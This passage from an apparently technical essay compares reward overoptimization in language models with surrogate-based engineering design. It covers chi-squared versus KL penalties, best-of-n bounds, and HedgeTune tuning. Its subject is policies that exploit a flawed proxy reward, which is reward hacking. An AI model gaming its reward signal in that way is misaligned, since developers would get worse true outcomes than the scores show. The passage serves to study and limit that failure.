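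### Chi-squared penalties

The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

χ² = average of π(y)/π₀(y) over the responses that π produces, minus 1.

In the heavy-tailed example, the KL divergence falls from 0.15 to 0.0003, while χ² rises from about 10⁵ to 10⁸. A limit on χ² would therefore rule out both policies.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove that a penalty based on χ² bounds the harm from a misleading reward. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the initial policy, and measure each reward in its own standard deviations. Then

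true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

The proof splits the proxy into r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance 1. Moving from π₀ to π can raise the average of the remainder by at most √χ². The proxy gain is therefore at most r times the true gain plus √((1 − r²)χ²), and rearranging gives the bound. The right side is a lower confidence bound on the true gain, with a margin that widens as the policy moves away from π₀. It implies a penalty on √χ² with strength √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation.

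For best-of-n, χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). The table assumes that the proxy score is a percentile and has a correlation of 0.9 with the true reward. The last column gives the effective sample size, 1,000/(1 + χ²), when a developer uses 1,000 labeled responses from the initial policy to estimate the new policy's true reward.

| n | KL | χ² | Guaranteed true gain, in standard deviations | What 1,000 labels are worth |
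|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 750 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 0.64 | 306 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 0.57 | 190 |
| 30 | 2.4 | 14 | −0.03 | 66 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 49 | −1.51 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 499 | −8.90 | 2 |

The KL divergence grows only with log n, but χ² grows almost in proportion to n, as the labels lose their value. The guaranteed gain also rises and then falls, peaking at n = 6. With a correlation of 0.5, it would peak at n = 3 and disappear by n = 5. These are worst-case figures, and a real reward model may keep helping at much larger n.

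Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, derive the same penalty from the theory of offline reinforcement learning. They measure how well the data cover a policy by the average of π/π₀ under π, which equals 1 + χ² and is larger when coverage is worse. They prove that penalizing χ² gives a guarantee based on single-policy coverage, which KL penalties do not give in general. Their practical method, χPO, changes one function in the DPO objective. The guarantee assumes that people's choices follow a single hidden reward, and single-policy coverage is provably not enough without that assumption.

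The experiments show a smaller difference between the KL and χ² penalties than the theory might suggest. In the RLHF test by Laidlaw and colleagues, the initial policy had a true reward of 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16. The best KL penalty reached 16.81 and the best χ² penalty 16.94. Both are far above the result without a penalty, but they differ from each other by only about one standard error, since the KL result had a standard deviation of 0.27 over five runs. Laidlaw and colleagues chose each penalty's strength by its true reward, which the Design-Bench rules would forbid. The χ² penalty seemed to work over a wider range of strengths, which is useful when nobody can tune it.

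The choice of what to penalize can matter more than the penalty's formula. Laidlaw and colleagues also simulated insulin dosing for diabetes patients, with a proxy reward that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. Slightly lower doses at each step led over time to very different glucose levels. Penalizing changes in the doses did not improve on the initial policy, even at the best penalty strength, but penalizing changes in the combined distribution of glucose levels and doses cut the loss by about a third.

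### Tuning the strength with a sample of true scores

Best-of-n needs no training, so a developer can change its strength at any time. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes HedgeTune, an algorithm for setting n. HedgeTune also tunes soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). A larger λ means stronger optimization, whereas a larger penalty strength means weaker optimization. Setting λ = 0 returns the initial policy, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. A third method, best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of responses and comes very close to the best policy for a KL penalty.

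HedgeTune needs a set of responses with both proxy and true scores. For soft best-of-n, it finds the λ at which the proxy and true scores are uncorrelated among the responses the method would return. Responses with higher proxy scores still tend to be better below that λ, but tend to be worse above it. In a synthetic test where the proxy was wrong only about its top 5% of responses, the tuned method achieved about 10% higher true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50 onward. With trained proxies, tuning recovered the peak true reward. When the proxy was misleading from the start, the best setting was λ = 0.

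The method relies on a theorem that the average true reward has at most one peak or trough as optimization strength increases. Khalaf and colleagues state this for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose a response has a true reward of 1 if its proxy score is between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward of best-of-n is then 0.40 for n = 1, 0.61 for n = 3, 0.07 for n = 30 and 0.63 for n = 1,000. The theorem holds if the true reward has at most one peak or trough as the proxy score rises. Otherwise, a search for the point of zero correlation could end at a trough, so the whole curve is worth computing.

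The labeled sample also limits how large an n the developer can assess. As the table shows, 1,000 labels are equivalent to only about 20 at n = 100. Labeling some of the responses that best-of-100 returns would be more informative, just as testing the chosen designs is more informative than testing random ones.

### Where the two problems differ

A policy is a distribution over responses, so it can give a risky response 1% of the time and keep the damage small, whereas a design is a single point, such as a risky aircraft that an engineer either builds or does not. The reward experiments also report the policy's average true reward, which counts every bad response, while Design-Bench's best-of-128 score ignores the failures. Caution should therefore look better in results from language models than in results from design benchmarks, even where the surrogates are equally reliable.

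A language model also gives the probability of any response, so developers can calculate the KL divergence, χ² and the weights for reusing old labels. A dataset of superconductors has no known probability density, so design methods rely on substitutes such as the energy in ARCOO or the designs that COMs find by gradient ascent. The language model's advantage is smaller if people compared responses from a different model, because KL divergence then measures distance from the initial policy rather than from the responses the reward model was trained on.

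True scores are usually cheaper for text as well. A person or a stronger model can judge a new response in minutes, and the developers can retrain the reward model on the result. Gao and colleagues calculate what this could bring if the total distance d is split into k equal rounds with fresh data in each. Assuming that α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the gain becomes

d(α − β log d + β log k).

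At the distance where the gain from a single round peaks, that gain is βd, and four rounds would raise it to about 2.4βd. The formula cannot hold for unlimited k, but it gives a rough estimate of the gain from a few rounds of testing.

The experiments above mostly took their "true" scores from another learned model, a weakness they share with the Superconductor task in Design-Bench. In their RLHF test, Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a policy directly on the gold model because enough optimization could exploit that model too. Gao and colleagues note that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between labels and what people want.

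### What engineers can borrow

In language models, reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL budget that suits one method is wrong for the other. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting any reward, while a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter its behavior. Distance measures in design have the same limitation, so a distance that is safe for one search method may not be safe for another.

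The shape of the best-of-n curve is more useful. Dividing it by d gives the straight line α − βd, so tests at two distances are enough to estimate the peak. In the one-dimensional example, a design at 0.5 has a true gain of 0.375 and a design at 1 has a gain of 0.5. The ratios are 0.75 and 0.5, which gives β = 0.5, α = 1 and a peak at 1. If noise gives each test a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimate of β from these two distances has a standard error of 0.45, nearly as large as β itself. Tests at 1 and 2 would reduce it to 0.11, but the design at 2 would be no better than the starting point.

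Gao and colleagues could extrapolate their curve because averaging the gold score over many prompts made it smooth. On a single prompt, the gold scores of the chosen responses jumped up and down as n grew. An engineer who tests one design at each distance is closer to the single-prompt case. Averaging several designs at each distance would give a smoother curve, but would still miss a sharp drop between the tested distances.
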